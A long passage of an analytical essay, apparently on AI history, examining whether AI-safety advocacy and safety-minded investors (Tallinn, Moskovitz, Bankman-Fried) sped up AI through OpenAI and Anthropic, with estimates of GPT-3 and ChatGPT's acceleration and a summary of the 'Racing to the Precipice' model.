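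Musk's later conduct suggests that ambition also played a part. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says that he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive in the autumn of 2017. These demands seem inconsistent with his objection to one person controlling AI. OpenAI published this account while defending itself against his lawsuit, so it had a strong reason to choose unflattering material. But it also reproduced messages from the time, including one in which his go-between, Shivon Zilis, said he sounded fairly firm about owning between 50% and 60%.

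Musk gave his account of the founding under oath in April 2026, during his suit against OpenAI. The judge dismissed the case in May because Musk had sued too late, so no court ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose its founders agreed on. His testimony is weaker evidence about motives in 2015 than the emails, because he gave it eleven years later as one side of a lawsuit. The emails also partly conflict with his complaint that OpenAI abandoned its non-profit mission. In November 2015, before the launch, he told Altman that a standard company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

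### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

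Altman was one of the few people who could know why OpenAI began, and here he credits Yudkowsky, the best-known campaigner, by name. But he may have had other motives for doing so. Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's harshest critics, and being told that he had helped to create it was likely to annoy him. It also suited Altman to share the responsibility with someone who said that OpenAI would get everyone killed.

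The part about DeepMind's funding is well supported, because the New York Times reporters independently describe the introduction to Thiel. The part about OpenAI depends on Altman's word. He and Musk never mention Yudkowsky in their published emails from May to December 2015, though people discussing salaries rarely list their intellectual influences. "Critical" is also vague. Yudkowsky may have convinced Altman years earlier that AGI was possible, or he may have helped spread the fear that made the project attractive to Musk. Either would count as an influence on OpenAI, but Altman already followed new technology for his job and might have started an AI lab without it.

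### A warning that came after the launch

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, someone emailed Musk to object to the lab's promise to give its technology away. The sender, whose name is blacked out in the published version, argued that openness would not solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger. The sender linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about whether AI should be open, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

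Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He fairly summarised the worry that, if AI suddenly became far more capable and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, he wrote, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, in part because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

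The sender had asked for caution about publishing, and Sutskever seems to have agreed in his reply. Holding back dangerous methods could slow their spread, which many people in AI safety wanted. But it would also keep OpenAI's most valuable results from its competitors, so outsiders would later find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was withholding them for safety or out of self-interest. The founders didn't hide this plan completely. While Wired was fact-checking an article that March, Brockman proposed telling the magazine that it might eventually be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved.

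Sutskever replied so quickly that he may have worked all this out before the email arrived. The exchange is still a rare record of OpenAI's founders responding to an outside warning as they received it. They discussed how much of their research to publish, but not whether to slow down.

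## Whether Anthropic and later companies needed safety-minded investors

The researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic raised much of their early money from people who worried about the dangers of AI. If others would have funded the company anyway, these investors mainly changed who owned it. If not, they helped add another serious competitor to the race to develop AI.

### Who paid for Anthropic

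Dario and Daniela Amodei took at least nine other OpenAI employees with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI cared too little about safety. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, also describes a struggle for control. Some of those who left believed that Altman had let them argue about the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 after he had already made up his mind. They were also in a hurry, because their own work on scaling laws implied that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, and a new company that waited might never catch up.

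On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Tallinn. The announcement also lists Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. It mentions other investors without naming them, and names no venture capital firms.

Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, and Anthropic listed his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh among the other investors, along with Tallinn. FTX put in $500 million, about 86% of the round, for non-voting shares. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* says FTX bought its stake in 2021, as do other reports on the bankruptcy. But Anthropic's announcement of the second round refers to the first as having happened "in 2021", which suggests the second was in 2022. FTX may have agreed to invest some time before Anthropic announced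 it.

| When | Amount | Main investor |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| By April 2023 | $300 million | Google |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital, a venture capital firm |
| September 2023 | Up to $4 billion | Amazon |
| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion | Google |

Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, and FTX provided 71% of that. From 2023, most of the money came from technology companies and ordinary investment funds.

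When FTX collapsed, its stake in Anthropic passed to the bankruptcy estate. A court let the estate sell the stake in early 2024, when the American Bankruptcy Institute put it at about 7.8% of the company. The estate sold most of the shares that March for $884 million, some of them to funds run by Fidelity. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale* reports that the last 15 million shares sold for about $452 million a little over two months later, with the venture capital fund G Squared buying the most.

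FTX's $500 million investment had therefore become about $1.34 billion, at a price that valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion. The proceeds went to the bankruptcy estate, and none of the money was available for AI safety. Tallinn had wanted safety-minded investors to displace others, but ordinary funds took over the largest investment that anyone connected with the movement had made in Anthropic.

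### How Tallinn came to lead the first round

Tallinn found Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while still working at Skype. There were about a thousand, mixed in with another author's posts on a shared blog. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he wrote software to put them in order and to cut off each discussion after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn eventually decided that Yudkowsky could write faster than he could read, and emailed him.

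Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in March 2009 at a restaurant at San Francisco airport and talked for four hours. Tallinn had been a sceptic. In 2023 he said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution* that he had tested Yudkowsky's arguments and found no flaws.

Of the investors in this history, Tallinn gives the clearest account of a warning changing what he did with his money. But he found Yudkowsky's essays himself and asked for the meeting, so it is more accurate to credit those essays than any campaign aimed at the rich.

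He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and presented the same arguments to people who would listen more readily to a founder of Skype. He also began investing in AI companies to get "a foot in the door". He didn't want to speed the companies up, so he tried to buy just enough to have a voice. He told founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he could give up profits and would never push them to take a defence contract. Most venture capitalists can't promise that, since they manage other people's money.

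Tallinn met Dario Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute. He later met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to support its safety research, but he did not invest in the company. When he heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him immediately. The movement had therefore given Anthropic a willing investor and introduced him to its founder years before Anthropic existed.

Leading a round is hard to reconcile with buying just enough to have a voice, since a lead investor usually helps set the terms and reassures other investors. Tallinn seems to have felt this tension. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another company could increase competition and speed up development. He still thought Anthropic was more careful than any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it or anyone else should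 be building such systems.

### Tallinn's defence

In 2025 Tallinn replied to critics in an online discussion of Anthropic's history. People often ask him why he invests in AI if it worries him. He thinks they usually assume, wrongly, that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He described his policy as, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He said that anyone who wanted to improve on this policy should consider three facts.

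One was that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds". In most of the alternative histories he could imagine, venture capitalists funded Anthropic from the start, as they had several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He also pointed out that he gives away more when he is richer, and he thought his giving was needed most if AI progressed quickly.

Together, the last two points make AI shares work like insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor puts $10 million into an AI company. The shares are worth $200 million if AI advances quickly and $2 million if it stalls. The same money in a fund of ordinary shares might be worth $20 million either way. If AI stalls, the donor is poorer than with the fund, but there is less danger to spend money on reducing. If AI advances quickly, the donor has ten times as much to give as the fund would have provided.

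Insurance is a good reason to own shares in AI companies, but it doesn't require anyone to fund a new one. A donor could buy Nvidia or Google shares from existing shareholders on the stock market. Those shares should also rise if AI advances quickly, and neither company would get any of the donor's money. In a separate discussion about whether governments should own part of the AI industry, one participant recommended this approach for that reason. An early stake in a successful start-up can grow much faster than Nvidia shares and may come with some influence. But insurance isn't a good enough reason to cause the harm if the start-up needed the donor's money. Tallinn's defence of leading Anthropic's first funding round therefore depends mostly on his claim that the company could have raised the money elsewhere.

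The insurance may also pay out too late. Tallinn agreed that he couldn't easily sell shares in private companies, and that his policy "does not work too well" if AI arrives very soon, which is when he thinks the money matters most.

A critic in the same discussion noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for Tallinn's giving, had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said about half of his giving wasn't in those figures, and that the totals depended on cryptocurrency prices and what he could sell. His giving seems to grow with his wealth, but up to then cryptocurrency may have contributed more to that growth than Anthropic had.

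### Would ordinary investors have paid in 2021?

Tallinn said the founders could "certainly" have raised the same amount at least as easily without him and Moskovitz, and might even have got a better price for their shares. He thought they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, safety-minded investors gave Anthropic freedom from pressure to make money quickly, rather than money it couldn't get elsewhere.

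Anjney Midha, another early backer, remembers those days very differently. The Twenty Minute VC, a venture capital podcast, advertised an interview with him about "the 21 VCs who said 'No'". According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, an unofficial summary, Midha introduced the founders to 22 venture capitalists, and the 21 who refused asked what GPT-3 was. Daniela Amodei also recalls that AI didn't excite investors in 2021.

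Both men have a reason to tell the story as they do. a16z's *Anjney Midha* lists Anthropic among his personal investments, and every refusal by another investor makes his own decision look better. Tallinn's version clears him of having sped up AI. Midha's is more specific, and it is strong evidence that Anthropic would have had to work hard to raise money. It doesn't show that the founders would have failed, since a company that has been refused 21 times can still approach another 50 firms. They might have lost several months or settled for less.

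Other companies with founders from OpenAI give a rough idea of how much ordinary investors would invest at the time. Covariant, which makes AI for warehouse robots, raised $40 million in May 2020 and $80 million in July 2021, two months after Anthropic's first round. The venture capital firm Index Ventures led both of Covariant's rounds. Adept, whose founders included a former OpenAI vice-president and two inventors of the transformer, raised $65 million from venture capitalists in April 2022.

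Venture capitalists were therefore willing to put tens of millions of dollars into companies like these before ChatGPT. Covariant already had robots working in warehouses, so investors could judge it more easily than a group that wanted to do research. Still, if Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest, the team that had built GPT-3 could seemingly have raised close to $124 million, perhaps in two instalments. Schmidt's involvement also supports this, since he was a conventional technology investor.

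The $580 million round would probably have been harder to raise without safety-minded investors. It was about nine times what Adept raised at around the same time, and Anthropic had some 40 employees and no product on sale. Even in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, most traditional venture capitalists avoided Anthropic because it seemed unlikely to catch up with its competitors and would need billions. That lasted until Spark Capital led the $450 million round in May.

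The most likely substitute for FTX was a large technology company. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by April 2023. Without FTX, Anthropic might have trained smaller models for a while, or gone to Google a year earlier on terms that gave Google more say. This is a guess, but Tallinn's claim about easy money looks much weaker for Bankman-Fried's investment than for Tallinn's own.

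It isn't clear how much concern about AI safety motivated Bankman-Fried's $500 million investment. His charitable fund gave to AI safety, but he was also investing in many kinds of start-ups while cryptocurrency prices were high. If he would have bought the shares without hearing about AI risk, outreach had little to do with the funding that was hardest to replace.

### What else early investors supplied

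Remmelt Ellen, the critic who started the discussion with Tallinn, thought Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and would have lost much of its support if the wider movement had turned against it. He admitted that the movement would then have alienated the founders and lost both its influence over them and its profits. He would have accepted those losses, and wrote that it would have been better to coordinate so that no new AGI company got started.

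Tallinn rejected the point about money, and Ellen largely gave way, accepting that by 2021 venture capitalists were interested enough that Anthropic could have raised perhaps a few hundred million dollars from them. Midha's story makes this doubtful. Tallinn did concede that having "aligned" investors to point to might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

This concession is significant because another investor's $20 million would have bought the same computers as Tallinn's, but a venture capitalist's investment wouldn't have shown worried researchers that one of AI safety's oldest donors trusted the founders. One commenter in a related discussion claimed that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that a very large part of the company's value came from that. "Most" is probably too strong, since the Amodeis and their colleagues already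 had reputations, and researchers who had worked with them at OpenAI didn't need Tallinn to vouch for them. But even a few good early hires could matter a great deal to a company with 40 employees.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early ideas about digital money and decision theory, turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which he says valued the company at $1 billion. By mid-2025 the company was planning a round at $170 billion, so he gave up an enormous return. He had read a private document in which Dario Amodei set out his views, and wasn't convinced that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He didn't want his investment to signal that they would be, or that starting another AI lab was a good idea.

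Anthropic had invited several people from the movement to invest, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit approval. He also considered a kinder explanation, that the founders wanted people who worried about AI to hold them to account. But as he remembers it, small investors like him would have bought in through a separate company, and its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes. Anthropic told him that this was common among start-ups. Dai believed that, but noted that other arrangements would have let the investors vote.

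He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because owning the shares might have made him think and speak more favorably of Anthropic. Tallinn had led the round but refused a seat on Anthropic's board, giving a similar reason.

Someone doubted Dai's account and asked whether he had said any of this at the time. The earliest public comment Dai could point to was from 2023, because he had thought it bad manners to discuss a private document before then. His worry about Amodei's views seems to go back to 2019, when he wrote a post complaining that too much discussion happened in private documents. That is some evidence that he didn't invent a principled reason for missing a fortune afterwards, as people sometimes do.

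Another commenter told Dai that he could have bought the shares and said publicly that he didn't endorse the company. The commenter argued that Dai's money was trivial beside everyone else's, so refusing to invest changed nothing. His refusal probably didn't affect Anthropic's budget, but he objected to lending the company his name, which no other investor could replace. The commenter who stressed early talent added that an investor who criticises a company tends not to be invited to the next round, and stands to lose money by supporting regulation that would hurt it.

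Tallinn had hesitated for the same reason. Around the time he invested, he discussed it on a call with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Looking back, he didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

### One investor's choice or a shared policy

People usually judge an investment by asking what would change if one particular investor stayed out. Tallinn admitted that his critics had a fair point under a different approach, functional decision theory, which tells a person to choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people like himself instead of single acts, and he noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed much the same policy as he did.

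The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a start-up wants $120 million, ten worried investors offer $12 million each, and ordinary investors would put in up to $80 million if there were room. If n worried investors take part, the start-up raises, in millions of dollars,

total = min(120, 12n + 80)

With all ten investors, the company raises $120 million. If one drops out, it still raises $120 million, so each can truthfully say their own money made no difference. If all ten drop out, it raises only $80 million, so together they added $40 million.

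Dai, whose refusal had prompted Tallinn's remark, didn't want this argument made on his behalf. He found it very unclear how to apply FDT in practice, and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He suspected that very few people's choices are really correlated with one's own, perhaps only those of copies of oneself in other possible universes. Investors who worry about AI still differ in their appetite for risk, moral views and trust in Amodei, so one investor's refusal doesn't logically imply that another will refuse.

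Someone else in the discussion argued that FDT could at most affect the choices of people who also believe in it. If an investor refuses only because of FDT, that is no reason to expect investors who have never heard of it to refuse too. Another participant thought the theory should allow for partial resemblance between people, which would leave Tallinn with some responsibility for what Moskovitz did.

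Dai's doubts seem right, but the critics don't need FDT. Anthropic's early investors influenced one another in ordinary ways. Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, and Tallinn talked his decision over with Yudkowsky and Soares. If Tallinn had refused and published his reasons, he might well have put off others who trusted his judgement. Ellen also proposed ordinary coordination, asking people who already knew each other to agree on something.

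If the movement had agreed not to invest, Anthropic would have had to replace much of the money in its first round and, if Bankman-Fried had joined the agreement, most of the money in its second. That would have been far harder than replacing Tallinn alone. But the agreement might not have held, because anyone who broke it stood to make a fortune and could have told themselves that the profits would go to charity.

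### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

By the time Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, a founder like him had little trouble raising money. The company raised $1 billion that September, about three months after he announced it and with no product to sell. Its investors included the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, publicly dismisses the idea that AI might wipe people out, so his firm clearly didn't need to share that fear to invest. This supports what Tallinn said about prominent founders, but it doesn't show that the same was true in 2021, before ChatGPT changed investors' minds.

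Musk depended on safety-minded investors even less when he launched xAI in 2023, because he was one of the richest people in the world. In May 2024 the company raised $6 billion from outside investors, again including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Musk presented xAI as a safety project, arguing that a "maximally curious" AI would be less likely to destroy humanity. VentureBeat reported that he also took on Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that got more than 90% of its money through Open Philanthropy. But xAI itself could pay for its computers and engineers without the movement's donors.

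If outreach contributed to xAI, it did so mainly by influencing Musk himself. Fear of AI may have been one of his reasons for starting the company, but by 2023 he also had a grievance against OpenAI and a large market to compete for.

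## How much sooner capabilities arrived

Outreach may have led to a company without speeding AI up by much. A rough formula for a single company turns the question into three numbers:

A = p × m × k

A is the expected acceleration in months, and the other letters mean:

- p: the chance that the company would not have existed without the outreach
- m: the number of months by which its key results came before the next-best source would have produced them
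- k: the share of that lead that lasts until advanced AI arrives

The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Someone who doubts that the outreach mattered might choose 0.2, 6 months and 0.25:

0.2 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.3 months

That is about nine days. Someone who blames the outreach might choose 0.8, 24 months and 0.75:

0.8 × 24 × 0.75 = 14.4 months

The higher answer is 48 times the lower one. Between the two, p and m each differ by a factor of four, and k by a factor of three, so no single input explains the gap. But m is the input most worth investigating, because it could be two years or ten, while p can't go above 1.

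The inputs p and m also tend to rise and fall together. A company with an unfashionable idea is hard to fund, which raises p, and its rivals are probably far behind, which raises m. DeepMind in 2010 fits that description much better than Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Multiplying the average p by the average m therefore understates the expected acceleration. With k at 0.5, the sceptic's p and m give 0.6 months and the critic's give 9.6. If both are equally likely, the expected acceleration is 5.1 months, but using the averages gives 3.75.

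The formula leaves out rivals who speed up because the company exists. It also gives the wrong answer when outreach helped create several companies. Suppose OpenAI reaches some result in January, and DeepMind would have reached it seven months after OpenAI and the rest of Google 24 months after OpenAI. Removing OpenAI alone delays the result by seven months, and removing DeepMind alone doesn't delay it at all. Removing both delays it by 24 months, although the separate effects add up to only seven.

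### What Google already had

Google had most of what it needed to build a large language model before OpenAI built GPT-3. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and in January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena, which it never released. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) puts the computing used to train Meena at about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of the roughly 3 × 10²³ used for GPT-3.

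Musk testified in 2026 that when he co-founded OpenAI, Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He was explaining why the world had needed OpenAI, so he had reason to exaggerate. But if he was even roughly right, Google could have built something like GPT-3 whenever it chose to, and m depends on how long Google would have taken to make that choice.

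Ben Cottier reached a similar conclusion in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which took him about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with around 30 experts. He found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers. They seemed to lack only the insight into how useful models like GPT-3 would be and how predictably they would improve with size.

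### OpenAI's bet on scale

OpenAI's researchers published that second insight in January 2020 as scaling laws. They found that a language model's error falls along a power-law curve as developers increase its size, training data and computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion. A company that has measured the curve on small models can estimate how good a large one will be before paying to train it.

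GPT-3, which OpenAI published that May, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Cottier estimates that its computing cost about $49 million, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, but the figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

henryaj quotes Karen Hao's account of a disagreement inside OpenAI over how quickly to scale up its language models. OpenAI had already built a modestly larger version of GPT-2, and Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips. Dario Amodei wanted to use all the chips for a single new language model. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that this would work, and some argued that a gradual approach would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him.

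If people who worked alongside the scaling researchers needed this much persuading, Google's managers might have taken much longer. This is the best evidence that one worried person brought a result forward. But Amodei's opponents were proposing smaller steps, which would still have led to bigger models. Without him, somebody might have reached GPT-3's size in two or three stages.

Waiting would also have made the investment cheaper. Cottier estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on computing when it copied GPT-3 two years later, roughly an eighth of the $49 million OpenAI had spent. Better chips explain part of the drop, and published methods and free software also made the job easier. A company that wouldn't risk $49 million on an unproven idea in 2019 might well have risked $6 million in 2022, which makes it hard to believe that m was ten years.

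### When others matched GPT-3

Cottier dates the models that matched GPT-3, and his notes on what drove their spread include estimates of when developers finished training them.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | About October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | About January 2022 | May 2022 |

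Gopher was better than GPT-3. OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, scored about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up Zhipu.AI announced in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3 too. Few organisations could compete. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind produced in the two years after GPT-3 involved a machine learning company that had more than $10 million.

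OpenAI's lead over DeepMind could be 7, 14 or 19 months, depending on which dates one compares. DeepMind finished training Gopher 7 months after OpenAI published GPT-3 and 14 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-3. DeepMind published Gopher 19 months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

None of these figures is m, because DeepMind's researchers finished Gopher knowing that GPT-3 had worked, and they might have taken longer without that knowledge. But Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

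Irving's account is weaker evidence than it first seems that AI would have come as fast anyway. His colleagues wanted the larger models for alignment research, so OpenAI's closest rival was pursuing a safety project, at a company that outreach may also have helped to create. The Google team behind Meena might be the next-best source on what would have happened without any of the outreach.

### Estimates of OpenAI's lead

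Cottier estimated that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is the most careful published estimate of a quantity similar to m.

He also estimated how surprising GPT-3 was, by asking when experts would have expected a model trained with that much computing. Cottier combined three dates:

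| Basis for the date | Expected arrival | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by a researcher who had trained large models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, with a 90% range of 5 to 17. Cottier thinks the range should probably be wider. The dates in the table are almost two years apart, so the average depends heavily on the weights, which he chose by judgment. With the July 2020 date alone, GPT-3 would count as barely early.

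Cottier also asked a narrower question than OpenAI's critics do. He imagined that OpenAI had built GPT-3 and kept quiet about it. If OpenAI had never existed, nobody would have seen GPT-2 either, and some of its researchers would have been working at Google. An m of 18 months or more is more plausible in that case, though nobody has estimated m for it as carefully.

Concern about AI also caused delays that offset some of the speedup. An OpenAI staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly because of concerns about AGI, and added, "But it's months, it doesn't really count." Cottier puts the delay at about four months, which is significant if OpenAI's whole lead was about six. DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher for about nine months, also partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

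### How rivals reacted to GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI tried to avoid excitement about GPT-3 by writing the paper without hype and discussing the model's weaknesses. According to Cottier, excitement grew enormously only later, when people with access to the model began showing on Twitter what it could do. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, again with a range of 1 to 18 months. He couldn't tell whether the cause was the paper, the publicity or inside information.

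ChatGPT had a much larger audience. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. In early November 2022, Sebastian Mallaby had proposed a book to Demis Hassabis about what Mallaby considered a fringe subject. Mallaby told Ferriss that ChatGPT made the subject mainstream "way earlier than I expected".

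By the end of April 2023, Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic and merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, as Semafor reported. Both moves suggest Google was in a hurry, but it might have made them anyway. Google's case also shows that m can differ between a capability and a product. Google had chatbots before ChatGPT but didn't release them to general users, so OpenAI may have been only slightly ahead in technology but much more willing to release it.

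Anthropic's fundraising gives a rough comparison of investment before and after ChatGPT. The company raised $704 million in its first two rounds. In 2023, investors put in or promised up to $6.75 billion, nearly ten times as much. ChatGPT surely contributed to the increase, but GPT-4's release that March may also have contributed, as may the fact that Anthropic had its own product to sell by then.

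### How many weeks was ChatGPT worth?

Paul Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release sped AI up by 1 to 4 weeks, and a critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates came from an attempt, in the comments on Christiano's RLHF post, to calculate the speedup from the increase in investment. The critic guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023 and that $10 billion of it would be due to ChatGPT, an increase of 2% to 5%.

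Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He then widened his estimate to allow for ChatGPT's other effects. The critic thought the extra money would go much more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, so the effect would be three to five times Christiano's one or two weeks, or 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse, which raised the average to 8 to 16 weeks.

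Another commenter thought these investment figures were inflated, because if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment. The commenter guessed that $50 billion was closer to the total for the major companies together. A lower total could make ChatGPT's effect look larger. If total investment was only $50 billion and ChatGPT still added $10 billion, the increase was 20%, which at Christiano's rate means capabilities arrived about two months sooner.

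Christiano's better objection was that ChatGPT only revealed what language models could already do. He thought people would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He wanted to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so on his view the early publicity gave the field a few months of extra investment at most. The critic can reply that a race between Google and Microsoft, once started, doesn't stop on the date when people would have been surprised anyway.

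### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic could have started the rush itself. Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released Claude much earlier but held it back to deal with safety concerns. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so he wasn't neutral, but his praise is more believable because he criticised the company in the same interview for not supporting a six-month pause.

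Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude can't have gained much time, because OpenAI was about to release a similar product. If Claude was ready for the public in August 2022, waiting put off the public excitement about AI by three months, until ChatGPT launched. After that, withholding Claude could still prevent it from causing harm directly, but couldn't put off the excitement any further.

Despite this, one critic thinks Anthropic sped up AI overall. In a 2023 online exchange, the critic guessed that Anthropic had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without a competitor. If so, OpenAI was reacting to a company whose chatbot hardly anyone outside the industry had seen.

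A defender of careful AI companies replied that releasing a product three months early doesn't bring advanced AI forward by three months. Researchers would have kept working without the release, and the leading companies already had plenty of money. The early release also got politicians' attention sooner, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down. The critic answered that early products attract talent, money and chips, so the effect should grow with time. The defender replied that all three would almost certainly have arrived before advanced AI anyway. If each comes three months sooner, it's hard to see how advanced AI could come more than three months sooner.

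The critic thought k was above 1, while the defender thought it was well below 1. Christiano apparently guessed that slower progress later would cancel about half of an early lead, which implies a k of about 0.5. If advanced AI turns out to need methods unrelated to language models, k for GPT-3 and ChatGPT could be close to zero.

### A model of racing and safety

A new competitor can do harm even if it doesn't make capabilities arrive sooner, because its rivals may take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

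A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

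s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With two teams (n = 2), full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Information makes this worse. If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble more. For μ up to en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

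1 − μn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

which is 67% in the two-team example. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety when a rival is close behind. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a limit of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. For μ up to e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

which is also 67%. The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these results for other cases:

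| Case | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger contest is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

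OpenAI added a team to the race, and by publishing GPT-3 it showed its rivals how capable it was. In this model, both would usually make a disaster more likely. But the model measures how much safety the teams give up and doesn't include time. The value of c − s only determines which team finishes first. If every team halved its precautions, the model would show a greater chance of disaster, but it couldn't show whether AI arrived a week or ten years earlier. Critics can use it to argue that OpenAI made AI more dangerous, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI made AI arrive sooner.

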